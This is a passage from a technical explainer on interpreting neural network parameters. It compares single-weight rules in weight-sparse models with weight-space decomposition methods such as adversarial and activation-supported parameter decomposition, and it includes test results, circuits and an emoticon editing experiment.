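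To compare circuits fairly, Zhang looked for the nodes behind the model's own decisions, including its mistakes, and limited how much normalisation could amplify the remaining nodes. He also compared circuits that reproduced their models' decisions equally well. These are the average results for 100 image classes:

| | No weights removed | 70% removed | 90% removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Modularity gap | 0.27 | 0.54 | 1.03 |
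| Share of nodes in a circuit | 15.0% | 15.8% | 15.8% |
| Share of remaining weights in a circuit | 22.8% | 24.2% | 24.9% |

Deleting weights increased the networks' modularity gap, which measures how much more cleanly a network's weights divide into groups than the same weights do when shuffled. The circuits behind the networks' decisions also contained fewer weights, but only because the whole network had fewer.

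The test itself may account for part of the small increase in circuit size. Fixing a random 10% of nodes at their average activations hurt the pruned networks far more than the original network. When Zhang used activations from other images instead of averages, one of the networks with 90% of its weights removed no longer had detectably larger circuits than the original. That would weaken the claim that pruning makes circuits larger, but it isn't evidence that pruning makes them smaller.

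Zhang suggests that training under a limit can organise the computation around few connections, whereas pruning removes weights from a computation already organised differently. This remains a hypothesis because the study didn't include a network of the same architecture trained with sparse weights from the start. The study shows that a network with mostly zero weights need not have simple circuits, but describing individual weights was not part of it.

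### Writing and testing a rule for one weight

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim took a different approach to weight-sparse models. They left the network intact and changed one weight at a time. This avoids the main problem that Drori found, because removing one weight doesn't force the rest of the network into a new way of solving the task. Their method also covers a broad sample of the training text, or a close substitute, instead of a single task. After zeroing the weight and measuring the KL divergence at every token, they take three steps:

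1. Keep the most affected tokens, which together account for 90% of the total divergence.
2. Show these tokens in context to a large language model, which writes a short Python rule meant to pick out the places where the weight matters.
3. Restore the weight only where the rule holds, and see how much of the damage this repairs.

The last step is possible because the network applies the same weight at every token, so the researchers can use its trained value at some tokens and zero at others. They also do the reverse, restoring the weight only where the rule does not hold. If L is the original loss and L_zero is the loss with the weight at zero everywhere, the two scores are

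recovery = 1 − (L_rule − L) / (L_zero − L),

inverse = 1 − (L_elsewhere − L) / (L_zero − L).

L_rule is the loss with the weight restored where the rule holds, and L_elsewhere is the loss with it restored everywhere else. Suppose the original loss is 2.3400 nats and zeroing the weight raises it to 2.3410. If restoring the weight where the rule holds lowers the loss to 2.3401, recovery is 0.9. If restoring it everywhere else lowers the loss only to 2.3409, the inverse is 0.1.

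A weight passes if recovery is at least 0.75, the inverse is at most 0.25, and the rule holds for no more than half the tokens. If coverage were not limited, a rule that holds for almost every token would score well without describing anything, because it would restore the weight almost everywhere. A random rule that holds for half the tokens gets a recovery of about 0.5, so a rule should not normally reach 0.75 by chance.

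The inverse often adds little information. If a weight affected only the prediction at its own token, each token's share of the damage would count towards exactly one of the two scores, so the scores would always add up to 1. Attention can carry the effect to later tokens, so the sum can differ from 1, but it stays close to 1 in the published examples.

One weight in Gao and colleagues' model follows an especially simple rule: it matters only when the current token is "import" or "from". Zeroing the weight changes the average loss by only 0.00042 nats. Restoring it at just those two tokens undoes the whole change, while restoring it everywhere else undoes none of it.

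### How many weights pass

The language model writes 100 candidate rules for each weight, and the method keeps the highest-scoring one. Some rules will score well by luck on the text used to choose them, especially when the weight's effect is close to numerical noise. Even in Pythia-70m, the dense model with the lowest pass rates, 12.0% of the sampled weights passed on that text.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim therefore scored the chosen rules again on ten separate samples of new text. They counted a weight only if its score on new text was high enough and reliably above what they would expect for a weight without a real description. The rates were much lower:

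| Model | Training text | Nonzero weights that passed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | Python code | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | Simple stories | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | Simple stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | Varied text | 0.4% |

For Pythia-70m, the share of descriptions that succeeded in repeated tests on new text was a thirtieth of the original share. Almost all of its apparently successful descriptions fitted little beyond the text used to choose them. A plausible description can also fail immediately. For one input weight of a neuron that responds to single quotes, a description about list items in single quotes recovered only 34% of the effect.

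The sparse models' scores were more stable across samples of text. About 85–90% of the variation in scores between weights remained when the sample changed, compared with 47% in Pythia-70m.

*The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, a conference abstract of the same work, gives higher rates of 17–35% for the sparse models and 5–9% for the dense ones, based on a single check on new text. The repeated check is more reliable because it removes more weights that passed by luck.

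Even these rates depend partly on which language model writes the rules. Pass rates differed by up to about 30 percentage points across the four language models tested, and stronger models found more successful rules. The four networks being described ranked in the same order regardless of which model wrote the rules, so the comparison between sparse and dense networks is more reliable than any single percentage.

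Drori's two models are the fairest comparison because they share an architecture and a training text. The gap between Gao and colleagues' model and Pythia-70m also reflects the difference between simple Python code and text of many kinds.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim add that most parameters in the sparse models have an explanation if zeros count as explained. This is reasonable in one sense, because a zero means there is no connection. But at least 85% of the weights that have an effect lack a description that passes.

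### Nine weights that detect digits

One neuron in Gao and colleagues' model responds mainly to numbers, and someone looking only at its activations would call it a digit detector. Each of its nine nonzero input weights has its own rule. Different weights matter for single digits, two-digit numbers and three-digit numbers, while others have more general rules about digits or respond to something else.

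As an invented example of such weights working together, suppose a neuron has three inputs that are 1 when the token has one, two or three digits respectively, with weights of 2, 1.5 and 1.8. The neuron then responds to any number of up to three digits. Zeroing the first weight stops it responding to single digits but leaves its other responses unchanged.

The researchers mark any of the neuron's weights whose removal changes the loss by less than 10⁻⁵ nats. Rules for these weights are less reliable, so the nine descriptions are not equally well tested.

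A neuron in Drori's sparse model gives a more complicated picture. It responds most strongly to verbs of speech, such as "whispered" and "announced". The researchers described the 20 input weights with the largest effects at individual tokens and sorted them into five groups:

| Group | Weights |
| --- | --- |
| Raise the neuron's activation on speech verbs | 6 |
| Lower it on verbs such as "thought" and "believed" | 3 |
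| Lowers it on "would" and "could" | 1 |
| Respond to commas and full stops | 7 |
| Respond to other specific words or phrases | 3 |

The neuron's activation is the sum of these contributions, so the activation alone would not reveal them separately. However, the groups are less certain than the word "detector" suggests. The weight for "would" and "could" failed the test, with a recovery of only 0.27, and the researchers included it partly because its rule fitted with those of similar weights.

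Another weight in this neuron has a rule that picks out the word "as". Its recovery is 1.22 and its inverse is −0.22. A recovery above 1 means the model predicts slightly better when the weight acts only on "as" than when it acts everywhere. The weight therefore helps on "as" and does a little net harm on other tokens.

### What the rules leave out

A rule that passes the scoring predicts when a weight matters, but doesn't explain what the weight computes there. In the speech-verb neuron, the researchers also called some weights activators and others suppressors, based on each weight's sign and the neuron's behaviour. These labels are sensible, but the scoring doesn't test them. A positive weight raises a neuron's total only when the incoming activation is positive, and dimensions of the residual stream can be negative. Multiplying the weight by its incoming activation at the tokens where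 the rule holds would test the labels, but would explain only the weight's effect on the neuron, not what later layers do with the neuron's output.

The rules also use only nearby tokens. One weight in the string-closing circuit stops the model from closing a string too early, and it matters only inside an open string. A quotation mark alone doesn't show whether it opens or closes a string, so the best rule based only on the current token scored −0.98, a clear failure. When the rules could also use tokens up to eight positions back, the best score for the same weight rose to 0.83, which is a pass.

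Rules based on Python tests of nearby tokens can't easily express properties such as whether a phrase refers to a person, or anything that depends on the start of a long passage. Some weights that the method fails to describe may therefore still have a simple description. This should matter more for larger models, which make more use of meaning and distant context.

Weak effects may explain part of the gap between sparse and dense models, but it is unclear how much. In every model, weights with larger effects were more likely to pass, and the dense models had very few such weights. The dense models' low pass rates could mean that their weights have no short description, or that each weight has too small an effect for the method to detect one. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim accept that both explanations are possible for weights with small effects.

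They do report that, among weights with larger effects, most of those in the sparse models passed, while the rules for dense weights held up less well on new text. This suggests that effect size isn't the whole explanation, but the dense models had so few weights with large effects that the comparison is weak evidence. A better test would match sparse and dense weights by effect size, then use enough text for the dense ones to reduce the noise to the same level.

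## Changing patterns of weights instead of single ones

In ordinary dense models, few single weights have a description that remains accurate on new text. If a connection between two features is a pattern across a whole matrix, a researcher can instead try to find that pattern and remove or alter all of it at once.

### A single weight as a special case

A network's n weights, listed in a fixed order, are the coordinates of a point in n-dimensional space. Changing a single weight moves the point along one axis, while changing many weights in fixed proportions moves it in some other direction. Braun and colleagues propose looking for a network's mechanisms among these other directions, partly because training changes the weights together, a little at a time, so anything the network learns is a displacement in this space.

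Within one matrix, the simplest pattern is an outer product uvᵀ, which reads along v and writes along u. A change to a single weight also has this form. Adding δ to the weight in row i and column j adds δ × e_i e_jᵀ to the matrix, where e_i is a vector with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. The change therefore reads along one input axis and writes along one output axis, and there is rarely a reason to expect both axes to be meaningful.

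Engineers already use outer products to adapt models. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a weight matrix and trains a few outer products to add to it. For a 768 by 3,072 matrix, one outer product has only 3,840 adjustable numbers but can change all 2.36 million weights. This kind of update improved OLMo-1B's answers to science questions, whereas training only the model's largest weights made them much worse.

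Removing a pattern also gets round the problem of rotated axes. Rotating the residual stream turns a matrix W that writes to it into QW, and turns the pattern uvᵀ into (Qu)vᵀ. Since

QW − (Qu)vᵀ = Q(W − uvᵀ),

removing the pattern, unlike zeroing a single weight, has the same effect on the outputs before and after the rotation.

### Earlier decomposition methods

Finding the patterns is the hard part. The attribution-based method of Braun and colleagues starts with a set of components, each with as many parameters as the whole network, and trains them towards three goals. The components should add up to the trained weights, any one input should need only a few of them, and each should involve few layers and low-rank matrices (sums of a few outer products). For each input, the method uses gradients to estimate how much each component matters to the output, then adds up the highest-ranked components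 and trains their sum to behave like the full network. In three toy settings with known mechanisms, the method recovered those mechanisms with a small error. One of the toy networks computed more functions than it had neurons.

Storing many components, each as large as the network, takes too much memory for larger models. *Stochastic parameter decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) therefore made each component an outer product within a single matrix. It also trained a second network to predict which components an input needs, and tested the predictions by weakening the others at random. Local loss landscape decomposition (Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey, 2025) also looks for directions in weight space, but it relies on how the loss changes near the trained weights instead of removing components.

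### Four requirements

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended the stochastic method to a complete, though small, language model. Their adversarial parameter decomposition writes each matrix as

W = u_1 v_1ᵀ + u_2 v_2ᵀ + … + Δ,

where Δ is a remainder that training keeps small. The sum can have more outer products than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows for superposition. Bushnaq and colleagues call each outer product a subcomponent, because several can be grouped into a larger mechanism, but they mostly study them separately. Here each one counts as a component.

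The method trains the components to meet four requirements:

1. Together with the remainder, they add up to the original weights.
2. Each input needs as few of them as possible.
3. Removing the others, partly or fully and in any combination, leaves the output unchanged.
4. Each component is as simple as possible.

A second network assigns every component an importance g between 0 and 1 at each token. In a test run, the component then has the strength

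m = g + (1 − g)r,

where r can be anything from 0 to 1. A component with g = 1 always stays at full strength. One with g = 0 can have any strength, and the output should not depend on which. Training penalises high importances, and it also penalises the KL divergence between the original predictions and those of the test run.

Meeting the fourth requirement took an extra penalty because an outer product, though simple, can still serve two unrelated functions, one when the activations point along v and another when they point the opposite way. The researchers saw signs of this, so they penalized components needed for many inputs, which encourages the method to split them.

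### Why an adversary chooses the removals

The third requirement rules out decompositions that look good but don't reflect how the network works. Suppose someone invents a separate component for every training text, chosen to give the right output on that text alone, and adds one last component so that they all sum to the network's weights. Every text then needs only one component, and removing all the others together leaves the output unchanged. But this decomposition is just a lookup table, and it fails the third requirement because leaving even a few of the supposedly irrelevant components on interferes with the output.

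The third requirement also deals with components that cancel each other, like the two opposing weights with c = −0.9. Both count as needed, even if removing them together changes nothing.

There are too many combinations of removals to test them all, and random ones usually change the output too little to be a strict test. Suppose 100 components are marked as unneeded, and 50 of them each add 0.1 to a score while the other 50 each subtract 0.1. Setting all their strengths at random between 0 and 1 typically shifts the score by only about 0.3, because most of the changes cancel. Removing only the 50 that add to the score lowers it by 5. The adversarial method looks for such combinations by gradient ascent, adjusting the strengths step by step to make the predictions as wrong as possible. Training then adjusts the components to keep the predictions accurate under those combinations.

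### A decomposed language model

The model has four layers and 67 million parameters, about 28 million of them outside the table of token vectors. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed its 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 components. Only about 10,000 ended up in use, and an average of 205 were needed for each token.

The loss was 2.72 nats with all the components at full strength and the remainders left out, compared with 2.71 for the original model. Using only the components marked as needed raised the loss to between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the cutoff for importance. The original model had reached that level after about 8–12% of its training compute, so those components alone leave out a good deal of what it learned.

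Removing components judged unneeded also does much more damage when a stronger adversary chooses which ones to remove. After 20 steps of searching for harmful removals, the KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83. After 320 steps it was 40.2, so removing the wrong combination of these components can still ruin the model's predictions.

When the researchers repeated the decomposition with half, twice and four times as many components, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 (by a slightly different count). This is evidence that the method does not create components just to fill the space available. In contrast, the number of features that transcoders used grew roughly in proportion to the number they were given. The components also gave a lower loss than transcoders for the same number of active units, but this advantage disappeared when both were trained on the same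 objectives.

### Components that span attention heads

Researchers usually study attention one head at a time. In this model, most components of the query and key matrices have nonzero weights in every head of their layer.

In the second layer, for example, one query component and one key component make tokens attend to the tokens just before them. Both are needed on almost all tokens (96.7% and 99.8%). In several heads, their interaction is strongest at short distances. Removing the query component sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them, while removing any other query component made no visible difference. Ablating a single head, or a single weight within it, would have revealed only part of this mechanism.

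A more selective pair detects phrases such as "it is". The query component responds to verbs like "is" and "seems", and the key component responds to "it". The query component often responds strongly after "she" or "he" too, but it usually isn't needed there because no matching key component is active. The detector sometimes mistakenly links a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

### A circuit for "her"

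After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the components behind this prediction while an adversary interfered with the rest. They found 150 components and traced the two strongest paths.

The first path carries information about gender. It runs from "princess" through the first MLP layer to the last attention layer, which moves the information to "lost". Removing the path's final component from the full model changes the model's top prediction to "his". The second path starts from "lost", detects that it is a verb, and makes object pronouns more likely. One component on the first path responds to female names and women, but also to unrelated text, much of it scientific.

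Without the adversary, the search found only six components, nearly all on the same two paths. On their own, they gave "her" a probability of 0.895, higher than the full model does. But when the adversary could set the strengths of the other components, the probability fell below 0.0005. In the same test, the 150-component circuit's probability fell only to 0.443. The six components can produce the answer, but they don't account for how the model suppresses competing answers. Drori found the same kind of failure in weight-sparse circuits, and this adversarial test is close to one a commenter on his post suggested.

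The same search for "The prince lost his crown" found 160 components, 95 of which were also among the 150 in the first circuit, at the same positions. When the model ran the princess sentence with only the six components from the prince's small circuit, it produced "his", which suggests that the model defaults to male pronouns unless something contradicts them. The researchers did not try to explain the rest of either circuit.

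### Editing one component by hand

If a component really has a describable role, someone should be able to change that role and predict the result. The researchers tested this on emoticons such as ":)" and ";)". In the down projection of the third MLP layer, they found six components that respond to the first character of an emoticon and respond little or not at all to the same characters elsewhere. They chose one and replaced its write direction u with a new direction, u′, that raises the score of the token "o". The matrix became

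W + (u′ − u)vᵀ.

The component still responded to the same thing, but it now pushed the model towards ":o", the surprised face. If the activations at the start of an emoticon have a strength of 2 along v, and u′ has length 3, the edit adds 6 units in the direction of "o". If the strength is only 0.01, the edit adds 0.03.

The edit made the model much more likely to predict "o" after the start of an emoticon, as intended. To measure side effects, the researchers calculated the KL divergence from the original model on the 20 tokens either side of each emoticon, and on all other text where the component was not needed. They compared the edit with LoRA updates to the same matrix, trained to produce "o" while changing other predictions as little as possible.

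| LoRA training examples | Side effects near emoticons | Side effects across the dataset |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | LoRA did better | Hand edit did better |
| 947 | LoRA did better | LoRA did better |

Goodfire's *Paper Summary* points out that the edit needed no training, but the decomposition behind it did. The LoRA updates also benefited from the decomposition, since the researchers used the component to pick training examples for those updates. The comparison covers one task, which they chose because the model seemed to have a few components devoted to it.

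Doubling a weight in the same matrix would have been a much weaker test. It would strengthen one neuron's effect on one axis of the residual stream, which would likely change many predictions slightly. Even if the change were large, researchers would still have to work out afterwards what the weight had been doing. The emoticon edit began with a claim about where the component acts, so the researchers could say in advance which token would become more likely and in what context, and the result could have contradicted the claim.

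The edit supports the description of what the component reads, but it provides little evidence about what the component originally wrote, because the researchers discarded that part. Five other components in the matrix also respond to emoticons, and a strong enough edit can override them, so the result doesn't show that the chosen component normally decides which emoticon the model predicts. A successful edit also doesn't prove that the component is a natural unit of the network. A LoRA update can change the same behaviour, and nobody claims that the update was already present in the network.

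### Many ways to divide a matrix

The two-by-two identity matrix, which returns its input unchanged, shows how the choice between decompositions can depend on the data. It equals the sum of

(1, 0)(1, 0)ᵀ and (0, 1)(0, 1)ᵀ,

but with p = (1, 1)/√2 and q = (1, −1)/√2, it also equals ppᵀ + qqᵀ. Nothing in the matrix favours either version. If the inputs are always (1, 0) or (0, 1), the first version needs one component per input and the second needs two, so the method would choose the first. If the inputs are always (1, 1) or (1, −1), it would choose the second.

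The components therefore depend on the data as well as on the weights. That seems reasonable, because something that no input activates is hard to call a mechanism. The components also depend on how the method defines simplicity and how heavily it penalises each failure, which is more troubling. If a network's real mechanisms are often active together, a method that favours few components per input may divide them in the wrong places.

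Bushnaq and colleagues argue that their approach assumes less than transcoders do, because every combination of components is a set of weights that the original network could have had. This limits how much structure the method can add that isn't in the network, but it doesn't guarantee a unique decomposition. They acknowledge that they have no general measure of a component's simplicity and that other penalties might work better. They also don't know how much resistance to an adversary to require. The components may not fit together into an account of the whole model if they require too little, but requiring too much can let random noise make even a good decomposition fail, as it can with circuits.

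There may also be no true decomposition to find. The researchers call components that meet all their requirements strong candidates for a network's real mechanisms, but say in a footnote that this assumes such mechanisms exist outside toy networks. An edit with predictable effects would still be useful even if the components were only a convenient description.

### Tying components to activations

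In *Weights Read and Write Features* (September 2026), Cao, Pruinelli and Thai try to narrow the choice by using activations. Their activation-supported decomposition trains a sparse set of features on the residual stream and pairs each feature with one component, an outer product that is on exactly at the tokens where the feature is active. The active components together have to reproduce Wx, where x is the input to the matrix W, and the features have to reproduce the residual-stream activations. The method can therefore learn from the matrix's output, whereas the adversarial method relies on changes in the model's final predictions, several layers later.

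They compared the methods on one matrix from each of three models. In one test, a language model was given four passages that activate one component and a fifth that activates a different component, and had to pick the odd one out. Random guessing gives a score of 0.20.

| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Activation-supported | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Transcoder | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
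| Adversarial | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

On the two larger models, the adversarial method's components were about as hard to tell apart as random ones. Counting only their stronger activations, as Bushnaq and colleagues had done, did not help much.

A second test removed the components that most affected a chosen feature and measured how much of the change fell on that feature compared with others. In Qwen-3-8B, removing activation-supported components was 6.7 times as selective as removing randomly chosen ones, while adversarial components did slightly worse than random, at 0.9 times. Readability and usefulness for edits did not always go together. In Gemma-2-2B, the transcoder scored only 0.29 on the first test but did best on the second, at 4.3 times the random level.

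These results seriously challenge the claim that adversarial decomposition will scale, but they come from the developers of a competing method. The second test also measures success by the features of a sparse autoencoder. Cao and colleagues trained that autoencoder separately, but the test still favours methods that look for the same kind of feature.

Cao and colleagues' method also drops two of the four requirements. Its components don't have to add up to the original matrix, and the unneeded ones don't have to be removable in every combination. They left these requirements out because adding them had mixed or harmful effects on their scores. Without them, a component can be easy to describe and still be a poor account of what the matrix contains, a weakness the adversary was meant to expose.

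Some evidence suggests that the components match real computations. Cao and colleagues decomposed all 72 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small into 442,368 components and looked for a circuit that other researchers had already mapped. The circuit completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They found components for several of its known steps. One attention head helps the model avoid repeating "John", and removing one of its query components and one of its key components greatly reduced its attention to the repeated name. Other components were too coarse. In a head that attends to what followed an earlier occurrence of the same word, one component responds to the token after any name, rather than only the token after "John".
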